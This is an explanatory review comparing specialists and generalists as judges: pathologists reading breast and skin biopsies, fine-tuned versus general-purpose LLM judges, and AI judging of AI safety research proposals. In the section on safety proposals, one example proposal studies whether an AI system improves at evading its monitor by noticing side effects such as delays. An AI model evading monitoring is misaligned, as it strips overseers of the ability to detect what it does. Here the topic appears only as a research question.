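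A recent trial suggests that AI assistance can help general radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that with the AI system, recalls rose from 9.06% to 10.4% of women, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. Together, these figures imply that detected cancers rose from 3.1 to 4.0 per 1,000 women. General radiologists' results improved, while specialists' results did not change significantly. Specialists may already have been finding the cancers the AI system flagged, or a smaller number of specialist readings could have hidden a change.

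### Biopsies at the extremes and in the middle

The gold label for a suspicious mammogram usually comes from a biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines under a microscope, so the label is also a judgement. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 American pathologists on 60 biopsies each, with one slide per biopsy. Three experts had first read all 240 biopsies independently and then agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. The possible diagnoses, from least to most serious, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

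| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Overall agreement with the panel was 75%. According to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, many pathologists were upset by the suggestion that nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. The test was harder than ordinary work because atypia made up 30% of the cases, compared with only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that 92.3% of diagnoses would match the panel's if the results were reweighted to the usual mix of cases. However, only about 38% of atypia diagnoses would match.

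Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, ran a similar test on moles and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each of 187 pathologists read 48 of 240 skin biopsies. Three experienced dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin, set the reference diagnoses. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing they had seen them before.

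| Diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same pathologist, second reading | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or mildly abnormal mole | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 46% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 77% |

The first column of percentages groups cases by the panel's diagnosis, and the other two group them by a pathologist's first diagnosis. Overall, pathologists disagreed with their own first diagnosis on 33% of slides and with one another on 45%. Much of the disagreement between two pathologists would therefore remain if one person did both readings.

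Diagnoses are less accurate in the middle categories partly because a moderate case can be misread as either milder or more severe, while a benign case can be misread only as more severe. Suppose a pathologist's impression of severity has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each middle category is one unit wide. The pathologist will correctly diagnose a case in the centre of a middle category 38% of the time and a case in an end category, one unit from the border, 84% of the time, though the impressions are equally precise for both. The middle cases are hard because they lie close to a border. The features that pathologists examine, such as a mole's size and symmetry, vary more or less continuously, so there is no natural point at which moderate becomes severe.

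### Specialty training and caseload

In the breast study, pathologists counted as experts if they had specialist fellowship training or reported that colleagues considered them experts. Experts agreed with the panel on 79% of readings, compared with 74% for the other pathologists, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Caseload mattered at least as much, with agreement rising from 72% among pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week to 80% among those who read 20 or more. Only six of the 115 pathologists had completed a fellowship in breast pathology, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of formal training.

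Skin pathology provides a better comparison. Elder, Piepkorn and colleagues found in *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation* (2018) that pathologists with specialty training, and those with more experience of melanocytic lesions, made more accurate diagnoses. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues used the same readings in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019) to compare 113 general pathologists with 74 dermatopathologists on each diagnostic class.

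| Panel's diagnosis | General pathologists' errors | Dermatopathologists' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or mildly abnormal mole | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 67.1% | 48.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 66.2% | 43.5% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 29.4% | 25.7% |

The specialists' advantage was largest for melanomas of intermediate thickness and small for thicker ones. Specialists made more errors than general readers on benign cases, but that difference could be due to chance.

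The specialists' advantage may come from a heavier caseload. These lesions made up less than a tenth of the work for two thirds of the general pathologists, but for only 5% of the specialists. Specialists were also more likely to work at academic centres. Longer experience does not explain the advantage, because 42% of the general pathologists had read such lesions for 20 years or more, compared with 12% of the specialists. The class-by-class comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of seeing more cases.

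Some of the specialists' advantage comes from a difference in threshold. The general pathologists erred mostly by choosing a milder diagnosis than the panel, and the specialists did so less often. To separate threshold from discrimination, one can treat each border between neighbouring classes as a yes-or-no test. The bell-curve measure used for the mammograms can then be calculated from the share of worse-class cases and the share of milder-class cases that each group placed above the border.

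| Border | General pathologists | Dermatopathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or mild / moderate | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Moderate / severe or in situ | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Severe or in situ / thin melanoma | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| Thin / thicker melanoma | 1.76 | 2.20 |

By this measure, the specialists discriminated better at every border. They also used lower thresholds at the first three. At the border between moderate and severe, for example, the specialists placed 59% of the severe cases above the border, compared with 37.5% for the general pathologists, but they also placed 15% of the moderate cases above it, compared with 11%. With the same discrimination but the specialists' false-alarm rate, the general pathologists would have recognised about 46% of the severe cases. The difference in threshold therefore accounts for roughly 8 points of the 21-point gap, and the difference in discrimination accounts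 for the other 13.

### Reference diagnoses set by specialists

All these figures depend on the diagnoses of a panel of specialists. If dermatopathologists learn to draw the line between moderate and severe in the same place, a dermatopathologist will agree with the panel more often than a general pathologist even if the line has no medical significance. Elmore and colleagues had no biological test to settle which skin diagnoses were right. In the breast study, they acknowledge that there is no evidence the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

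In the skin study, Elmore and colleagues also replaced the panel's verdict with the most common diagnosis among the participating dermatopathologists, and then among all the participants. More than 40% of readings in the three middle classes still disagreed with the reference, so the difficulty of these classes is not specific to the three panel members. This check does not show how much of the specialists' advantage would remain if the reference were set without specialists.

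The bias is greater when researchers compare an original report directly with a specialist's review. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two dermatopathologists at a melanoma centre re-examined 121 lesions, and their diagnoses differed from the original ones in 56% of cases. In such a study, every disagreement counts as an error by the first pathologist. Suppose two doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. They will disagree on 32% of cases. If researchers treat one of them as the standard, that doctor will appear perfect and the other will appear to be wrong 32% of the time.

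The dermatopathologists at the melanoma centre also worked in a team with access to clinical findings and magnified images of the skin, so the extra information may have helped them as much as their expertise did. Case mix is another source of distortion. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) covers 610 breast specimens sent to a specialist laboratory for consultation or a second opinion. Pathologists have more reason to send a puzzling case than an obvious one, so disagreement was probably more common among these specimens than it is in ordinary work.

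A German study found that specialists often disagreed with one another. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from eight university hospitals. All eight agreed on 424 lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel labelled non-invasive melanoma. One expert gave that diagnosis to 4.7% of all lesions and another to 18.6%, so even highly experienced specialists apply very different thresholds.

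The panel's final diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 118 cases. The eight experts were unanimous in only 11 of these. Local pathologists disagreed with the panel on 2.6% of the lesions where the experts agreed with one another, and on 29% of those where the experts were split. Counting all 118 cases as local errors would be a mistake, because in most of them at least one expert had also rejected the panel's final diagnosis.

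### Second opinions and the ordinary mix of cases

Piepkorn and colleagues also used the skin readings to simulate second opinions. When two pathologists disagreed, the simulation added a third reading and used either the majority diagnosis or the middle one of the three.

| Readers | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| One general pathologist | 52.8% |
| General pathologists throughout | 50.1% |
| General pathologist, then dermatopathologists | 40.7% |
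| One dermatopathologist | 40.5% |
| Dermatopathologists throughout | 36.7% |

One dermatopathologist did as well as a general pathologist backed by dermatopathologists. Adding more general pathologists barely helped because most of them tended to give milder diagnoses than the panel, and voting cannot remove a bias that most voters share. Voting did remove occasional diagnoses that were too severe. On benign cases, general pathologists reading together were wrong 2.0% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a single dermatopathologist.

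Benign cases matter because they are so common. In figures from a large American health plan that Elmore and colleagues used, 83% of these skin biopsies were benign or only mildly abnormal. Weighting the single-reader error rates by the plan's mix of cases gives 17.0% for general pathologists and 17.4% for dermatopathologists. The specialists' large advantage in the test disappears because their slightly higher error rate on the many benign cases offsets their much lower rate on the few difficult ones. If the specialists did worse on benign cases only by chance, and the two groups' true error rates on those cases are equal, the specialists' overall advantage would be about 2 percentage points. These totals also count a missed melanoma and an unnecessary minor operation as equal errors, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

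A laboratory doesn't have to send every biopsy to a specialist, because pathologists have some idea which cases they might get wrong. In the skin test, they wanted a second opinion on 43% of readings. Providing one only for those readings reduced the overall error rate from 47.9% to 45.5%, while providing one for every case reduced it to 44.8%.

In the skin data, specialists outperformed general pathologists mainly in hard cases, where the choice was between neighbouring diagnoses, and had little or no advantage in the easiest ones. But dermatopathologists still disagreed with the panel on 69% of moderately abnormal moles, and on 65% even when further dermatopathologists helped to settle disagreements.

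## General-purpose and specially trained AI judges compared

Dermatopathologists differ from general pathologists in training, caseload and workplace, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage comes from training. The effect of training is easier to isolate in AI judges, because a developer can train one copy of a model to judge, leave another unchanged and give both the same items. Few published comparisons do this. Many compare a small specialised judge with a much larger general model, which mixes the effects of training and size.

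### How training turns a model into a judge

The correct verdicts for fine-tuning a judge can come from people, stronger models, or existing records such as journals' decisions on submitted papers. A judge that reasons before its verdict usually also needs written explanations to learn from. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a common method to get these explanations in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They had GPT-4o write several reviews of each pair of answers, then sorted the reviews by whether their verdicts were correct.

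In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct reviews word by word. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also uses the incorrect reviews, and minimises

−log σ(β × (gain of the correct review − gain of the incorrect review))

A review's gain is the rise in the logarithm of its probability since training began. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The correct review only has to become more likely relative to the incorrect one, so the model doesn't have to copy either exactly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reviews and receives a reward for correct verdicts, as in Liu and colleagues' scheme.

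Training examples can also narrow the judge in ways the developer did not intend. A judge trained only on comparisons between two answers gets no practice at scoring a single answer. If every example is about helpfulness, prompting the judge to assess safety may have little effect. The answers in the examples also come from the models of a particular year and contain the mistakes those models tended to make.

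### Early fine-tuned judges and GPT-4

Four early specialised judges came close to GPT-4 on tests their own developers had built. In *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tried the judges on one another's tests. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones.

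| Judge | Training task | JudgeLM's test (choosing) | PandaLM's test (choosing) | Prometheus's test (scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Scoring two answers side by side | 79% | 68% | 0.65 |
| PandaLM 7B | Choosing between two answers | 66% | 69% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | Choosing and scoring | 77% | 72% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | Scoring one answer | 54% | 45% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | General-purpose | 85% | 74% | 0.74 |

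Prometheus was the only one of the four specially trained judges to beat GPT-4 on its own test. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for that test, so Prometheus had learned to predict GPT-4's scores better than the version of GPT-4 in this comparison could. When Huang and colleagues used Prometheus to choose between two answers by scoring each one and comparing the scores, it did worse than every other judge. When they asked it to choose directly, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test was only 25%. Auto-J, which was trained both to score single answers and to choose between two, did better on unfamiliar tests and even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

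Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, a collection of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer is more polished, for example longer or more fluent. On these parts, the fine-tuned judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time and GPT-4 64% to 77%, while guessing would give 50%. A judge that is right 20% of the time can evidently tell the two answers apart but is biased toward the more polished one.

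New instructions made little difference to the fine-tuned judges. When prompted to look specifically for invented facts in answers to questions, Auto-J was right 58% of the time, compared with 60% under its usual prompt. The one clear exception was a test of which answer was safer, where a tailored prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 72% to 87%. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for one task, which sort inputs into fixed categories regardless of the prompt. The version published in 2025, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, repeats this conclusion.

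These results are mainly of historical interest, because the judges and the GPT-4 of that time are obsolete. They also don't show that fine-tuning caused the failures, since GPT-4 was presumably far larger than any of the four judges, and a 7B model that was never trained as a judge might have failed the same tests.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

Singh and colleagues compared judges built from the same base model, which removed the difference in size. They took Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and collected 20 solutions to each problem from each of nine models. Four older or smaller models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five newer or larger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. A judge got credit for a pair only if it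 chose correctly both before and after the order of the solutions was swapped, which random guessing would achieve on 25% of pairs.

Singh and colleagues trained some judges on the weaker group's solutions and others on the stronger group's, using the same problems for both. For simplicity, call these solutions old and new, and let A(old → new) be the accuracy of a judge trained on old solutions and tested on new ones. They measured

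loss on new solutions = A(old → new) − A(old → old)

gain from retraining = A(new → new) − A(old → new)

The sum of the two is A(new → new) − A(old → old), which compares two judges, each working on familiar material. The last column of the table gives this sum in percentage points, like the others.

| Base model | Training | Loss on new solutions | Gain from retraining | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
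| Llama 8B | Supervised | −4.1 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Ministral 8B | Supervised | −4.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +4.1 |
| Mistral 24B | Supervised | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | +1.2 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −0.3 |

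Every judge trained on old solutions was less accurate on new ones. When the training included DPO, judges retrained on new solutions did about as well on them as the original judges had done on old ones, or better, so most of the loss came from outdated training examples. With supervised fine-tuning alone, retraining recovered much less, so more of the loss there may come from new solutions being harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes.

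Training judges on new solutions and testing them on old ones did less harm than the reverse. These judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on old solutions than judges trained on the old ones. A developer may not need to retrain a judge from scratch to handle new solutions. When Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on old solutions and continued training them on new ones, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on new solutions.

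Unfamiliar questions were a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy on new solutions to training problems with their accuracy on problems they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest model usually lost the most. The judges may have partly memorised the answers to the training problems, which would help them mark new solutions to those problems but not solutions to unseen ones.

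In a second experiment, with multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the loss on newer answers was only 0.1 to 1.8 points. The broader mix of subjects may explain the smaller loss, but the type of question and the amount of training data also differed. Both experiments compare specialised judges with one another, so a loss does not mean that a judge is less accurate than the general model it was built from. For example, a judge that gained 15 points of accuracy from training could lose 6 and still be 9 points ahead of the general model.

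### Specialised and general judges of similar size

*JudgePanel* reports results for general models and specialised judges at two sizes. RewardBench and JudgeBench are the collections described earlier, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content.

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 57.7% | 78.8% | 65.7% |
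| JudgeLRM-7B | Specialised | 55.8% | 76.3% | 66.5% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | Specialised | 63.4% | 89.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | Specialised | 63.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Specialised | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% |

Among the 7B models, one specialised judge clearly beat the general model, and the other was slightly worse than the general model on two of the three collections. At 70B, the specialised judges clearly beat Llama only on RewardBench. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general model trained to reason at length, almost matched them on RewardBench and beat them by more than 10 points on RM-Bench. Reasoning training can evidently improve a judge as much as specialised training does.

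Specialised training did not eliminate position bias. On JudgeBench, three specialised judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 21% to 30% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 28% and 31% for the two 70B general models. The specialised judges were slightly more consistent on this collection, but not on every other one. Feng and colleagues' earlier result, that five of six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their base models, is better evidence that training can help, because it compares each judge with the model it was trained from.

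JudgePanel, a paper by Amazon researchers, tests a judge they built themselves. They had several models discuss pairs of answers from real chatbot conversations, and kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the verdict a human had given. They then trained a single model to write out such a discussion by itself. For Qwen3-14B, the full training raised accuracy from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. A 32B model gained almost as much.

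These gains came without increasing model size, and the training conversations did not overlap with the tests. Most of the improvement depended on the discussions, as the 14B model reached only 87.8% and 76.3% when it learned from the verdicts alone. The judge was trained to compare answers on many subjects, which is a different kind of specialisation from learning one subject or criterion.

### Safety filters on unfamiliar criteria

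Safety filters are a narrower kind of judge, trained to detect undesirable content. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) compared the general model Qwen2.5 7B with four safety filters and Prometheus 2, a later version of the judge in Huang's study. The researchers had built none of these models. The specialised models were similar in size to Qwen, at 7B to 9B parameters, except for one 27B filter.

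They scored the judges by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged items that deserved a flag and recall is the share of deserving items that the judge flagged. Averaged over the tasks each could attempt, all five specialised models scored below the general one. The two versions of ShieldGemma, a Google filter, did about as well as guessing. Llama Guard 3 struggled to recognise text that could damage a brand's reputation, which is not something a safety filter normally looks for. None of the filters could judge whether a statement was true or whether two statements meant the same thing.

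Granite 3 Guardian, the best of the five, beat the general model in four of the six categories within its intended use. Together with its lower average, this is the clearest sign of a trade-off in the study. Prometheus 2 is supposed to accept any criterion, yet it beat the general model only at spotting personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that it did poorly because it had not been trained to give yes-or-no verdicts, or because it had no reference answers.

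The test had weaknesses that partly favoured the general model. Qwen2.5 7B was the only conversational model with 8B parameters or fewer to pass an earlier selection round, which used some of the same items. The specialised models were therefore compared with the best small generalist rather than a typical one. The test also had only 534 items, with as few as 34 in one category, and one person labelled them.

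### A separate judge for each criterion

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues reported much better results from very narrow judges in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026). They trained six judges from the same Qwen3-8B model, each for one yes-or-no criterion. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged.

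Each judge first received ordinary examples, in which an answer either meets the criterion or doesn't. Two such answers usually also differ in subject, length and style, so the examples do not isolate what decides the verdict. A second model therefore rewrote each answer to reverse its label while changing as little else as possible. For instance, it might change only the temperature in a correct answer about the boiling point of water. A third model checked the rewritten answer against the original in both orders. The judge then learned to label single answers and to choose between the two versions.

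Each score below is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", in percent. The fourth column shows scores for the full method with rewritten answers.

| Criterion | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Trained on ordinary examples | Full method | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 53.9 | 35.9 |
| Criminality | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 72.5 |
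| Safety leakage | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 83.7 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Correct settings for a software tool | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 78.6 | 76.1 |

The small judges beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three general models from leading developers, by an average of 11.8 points, but lost to it on one criterion, the settings for a software tool. Zangooei and colleagues work for Huawei and were testing their own method, but most of the advantage came from having labelled examples. Ordinary examples alone produced 13.4 of the 15.9 points that training added to Qwen3-8B.

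The larger models had no labelled examples. They worked from instructions alone and ran once, while each small judge's score is an average of ten runs. The lack of examples matters especially for criteria that people can interpret in different ways. If half the items deserve a "yes", a judge that gives every item the same verdict scores 33 on this measure. GPT 5.6's 35.9 on AI-like writing could therefore reflect a misplaced cut-off rather than an inability to tell the texts apart. A few labelled examples in the prompt might correct that with little effort. The comparison shows that a small judge with examples can beat a large one without them, but not that the large one is worse at telling texts apart.

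Zangooei and colleagues also trained judges only to choose between two answers, then tested them on labeling single answers. Their average score was 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. Training on pairs hardly improved the labeling of single answers, even on the same criterion, but it did no harm. The severe losses that Huang and colleagues saw when the form of the task changed are therefore not inevitable. LoRA may have helped prevent them by leaving the original model intact.

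### Uneven skill in general-purpose models

A model can become a specialist without anyone training it to judge. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small general-purpose models, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, as judges. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was right. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, such as choosing a sensible continuation of a text.

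Qwen2.5-7B, when it had to answer in about one word, was right on 95.9% of the mathematics items but only 58.7% of the general ones, a gap of 37 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points for Phi-4 and Qwen 3 models. Size cannot be the main reason, since Qwen 3 includes an 8B model. Laddha and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's general training contained a lot of mathematics, though other differences between the model families could also be responsible.

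Part of the gap arose because judges had to give a quick verdict. Giving Qwen2.5-7B time to reason raised its accuracy across all subjects from 77% to 87%. Time to reason often helped judges in general reasoning, but more than half of them did slightly better without it on mathematics, probably because checking a final number against the correct one takes little thought.

The judges' ranking also depended on the type of verdict. Phi-4 was the best at deciding between right and wrong but came ninth at scoring whole conversations, where its rank correlation with the reference scores was only 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model trained further in reasoning, came first with 0.57. Two larger AI models had supplied the reference scores, so the result may partly reflect similarities in how the models reason. When the judges were compared with human scores of summaries, Phi-4 was again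 slightly ahead of Phi-4-Reasoning.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation between subjects. It compared 21 general-purpose models and deliberately left out specially trained judges, which were also absent from Norman and colleagues' audit. Each test item was a pair of artificial conversations about a document from machine learning, biomedicine or finance. One conversation contained a single planted flaw. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

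Tang and colleagues rated judges and test items on one scale with the formula

chance of a correct verdict = judge's strength / (judge's strength + item's difficulty)

They then converted the strengths to Elo points, the units of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 92 points ahead of GPT-5.5, so on an item that GPT-5.5 would get right half the time, Gemini would be right about 63% of the time. The judges spanned nearly 1,200 points, and their order was broadly the same in all three subjects.

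This is compatible with the uneven results in SLMJury, because the two tests vary different things. RankJudge uses the same seven types of flaw in every subject, including self-contradiction, evasion, poor organisation and forgetting an instruction. A reader can often notice that an assistant has contradicted itself about a bond or a protein without knowing much about either. The result is good evidence that skill in spotting such flaws carries over between subjects, but weaker evidence about errors that only a biologist would recognise.

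The ranking itself also has two limits. First, GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write new ones, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. Second, the main ranking leaves out the hardest 5% of pairs, where a human check found the most labelling errors. Putting them back hardly changed the order, but the labelling errors could hide any advantage a specialist had in hard cases.

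### Where training costs breadth

To show that specialisation makes a judge less broadly capable, an experiment should compare a specially trained judge with a model of the same size that lacks this training, on items both inside and outside the scope of the training. None of these comparisons cleanly meets all of these conditions.

| Comparison | Untrained judge of the same size | Inside the training's scope | Outside it |
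|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | Near GPT-4, and ahead in one case | Mostly far behind GPT-4 |
| Singh and colleagues | No | Used as the baseline | Up to 6 points lower on newer answers and 10 on unseen questions |
| *JudgePanel*, its own judge | Yes | Conversations used for training | 5 and 15 points higher on two new collections |
| Biskupski and Kleber, Granite Guardian | Nearly | Ahead in four of six categories | Behind on average over all categories |
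| Zangooei and colleagues | Yes | 16 points higher on average | About the same when the form of verdict changed |

The trade-off is clearest when the criterion changes, as with the safety filters. Training on varied comparisons did not have this drawback for JudgePanel's judge, which improved on material it had not seen. Singh and colleagues' judges fall in between, since they could still judge newer solutions and new problems but lost some accuracy. The gaps in a model's training therefore seem to matter more than whether it was specially trained.

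Developers also have a remedy that is not available with human specialists. Because Zangooei's judges are small add-ons to one model, a developer can load the right one for each familiar criterion and use the original model for everything else. Suppose a share f of the requests involves new criteria, which are about as hard as the six in the test. The average score would be

90.4 × (1 − f) + 74.5 × f

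This stays above Gemini's 78.6 until f reaches about 74%. A company with a stable list of checks could therefore gain a lot from specialised judges, even if each is useless outside its own criterion. The calculation assumes someone knows which criterion applies and has labelled examples for it. The untrained 8B model would have to judge any failure nobody had anticipated, and a larger general judge would probably do better on those.

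### General-purpose judges in medicine

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies, 43 of which did not use specialised judges, although medicine seems an obvious place for them. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies and were the only kind of judge in 27. These figures mostly describe research practice, since only one study had reached routine use and four had produced prototypes.

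Most of the studies provided little basis for this choice, although the evidence from other fields doesn't prove it wrong. Thirty-six of the studies did not test for bias, and 13 involved no human experts. Where researchers did check agreement with experts, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for well-structured tasks such as clinical documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

Physicians often disagree about the same cases, so the lower figures don't necessarily leave room for a medically trained judge to do better. In two of the reviewed projects, AI judges agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another. In MedHELM, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of AI judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. In HealthBench, agreement between model and physician covered nearly the same range as agreement between physicians. A specialised judge could hardly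 improve on these scores, even if it caught dangerous errors that the general judge and many physicians missed. To measure that advantage, researchers would need cases in which the right answer later became known, as with the mammograms.

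## AI and expert judgement of research ideas

Nobody learns what a research idea was worth if it was never tried, whereas doctors can often find out later which women had cancer. AI companies hope to have AI systems do safety research, so someone will have to decide which ideas deserve computing time. Studies from 2026 tested AI judges on such decisions using several substitutes for an answer key, including experts' opinions, journals' decisions, conference reviewers' scores and experimental results.

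### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Their test is unrelated to the design test of the same name. They started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team discarded some of the questions and added others. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of the 45 final questions. One question is how to anticipate attacks that a safety test does not cover. One proposal for answering it is to measure whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitor when it can see side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

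Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Before discussion, the preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help; agreement afterwards was 49%. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. The 68% figure rests on about 60 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be luck.

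An AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which a partner can correct. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighting importance, feasibility and novelty differently. A specialist might settle some disputes about expectations, but differences in weighting are closer to taste, as defined in the scoring model.

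### How the filter chose the 92 pairs

The test includes a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. After limiting each proposal to ten appearances, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs.

These cases are hard because they have no answer key, but at least one expert saw a large difference between the proposals in each. A model that does badly has missed differences that an expert found clear. The test doesn't show how models or people would judge two nearly equal proposals.

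Other researchers agreed with 77% of the labels on the 85 pairs where their scores were not tied. The two scores for a pair often came from different people, because many pairs combine proposals from different questions. Baig and colleagues also report 83% agreement when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, one of them 38, so the test depends heavily on their taste. Some labels are presumably also wrong. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and that the researcher who supplied the label and the one who checked it are each right with the same probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

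p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives a p of about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels. But wrong labels explain little of a weak judge's low score. With this share of wrong labels, a model that matches 60% of the labels would be right on about 64% of the pairs.

### Scores close to guessing

The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). Each model gave the probability that one proposal had beaten the other, and Baig and colleagues averaged its answers over both orders, with and without the motivating question. The 95% margin of error for a judge who guesses on 92 pairs is

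1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.102

or about 10 percentage points, so a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%. Every model falls within that range or at its edge. A single guesser has about a 4% chance of getting at least 55 pairs right, which is Fable 5's score, but if 19 guessers took the test independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about half.

Fable 5 may still have some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both settings. But these results all come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent confirmation.

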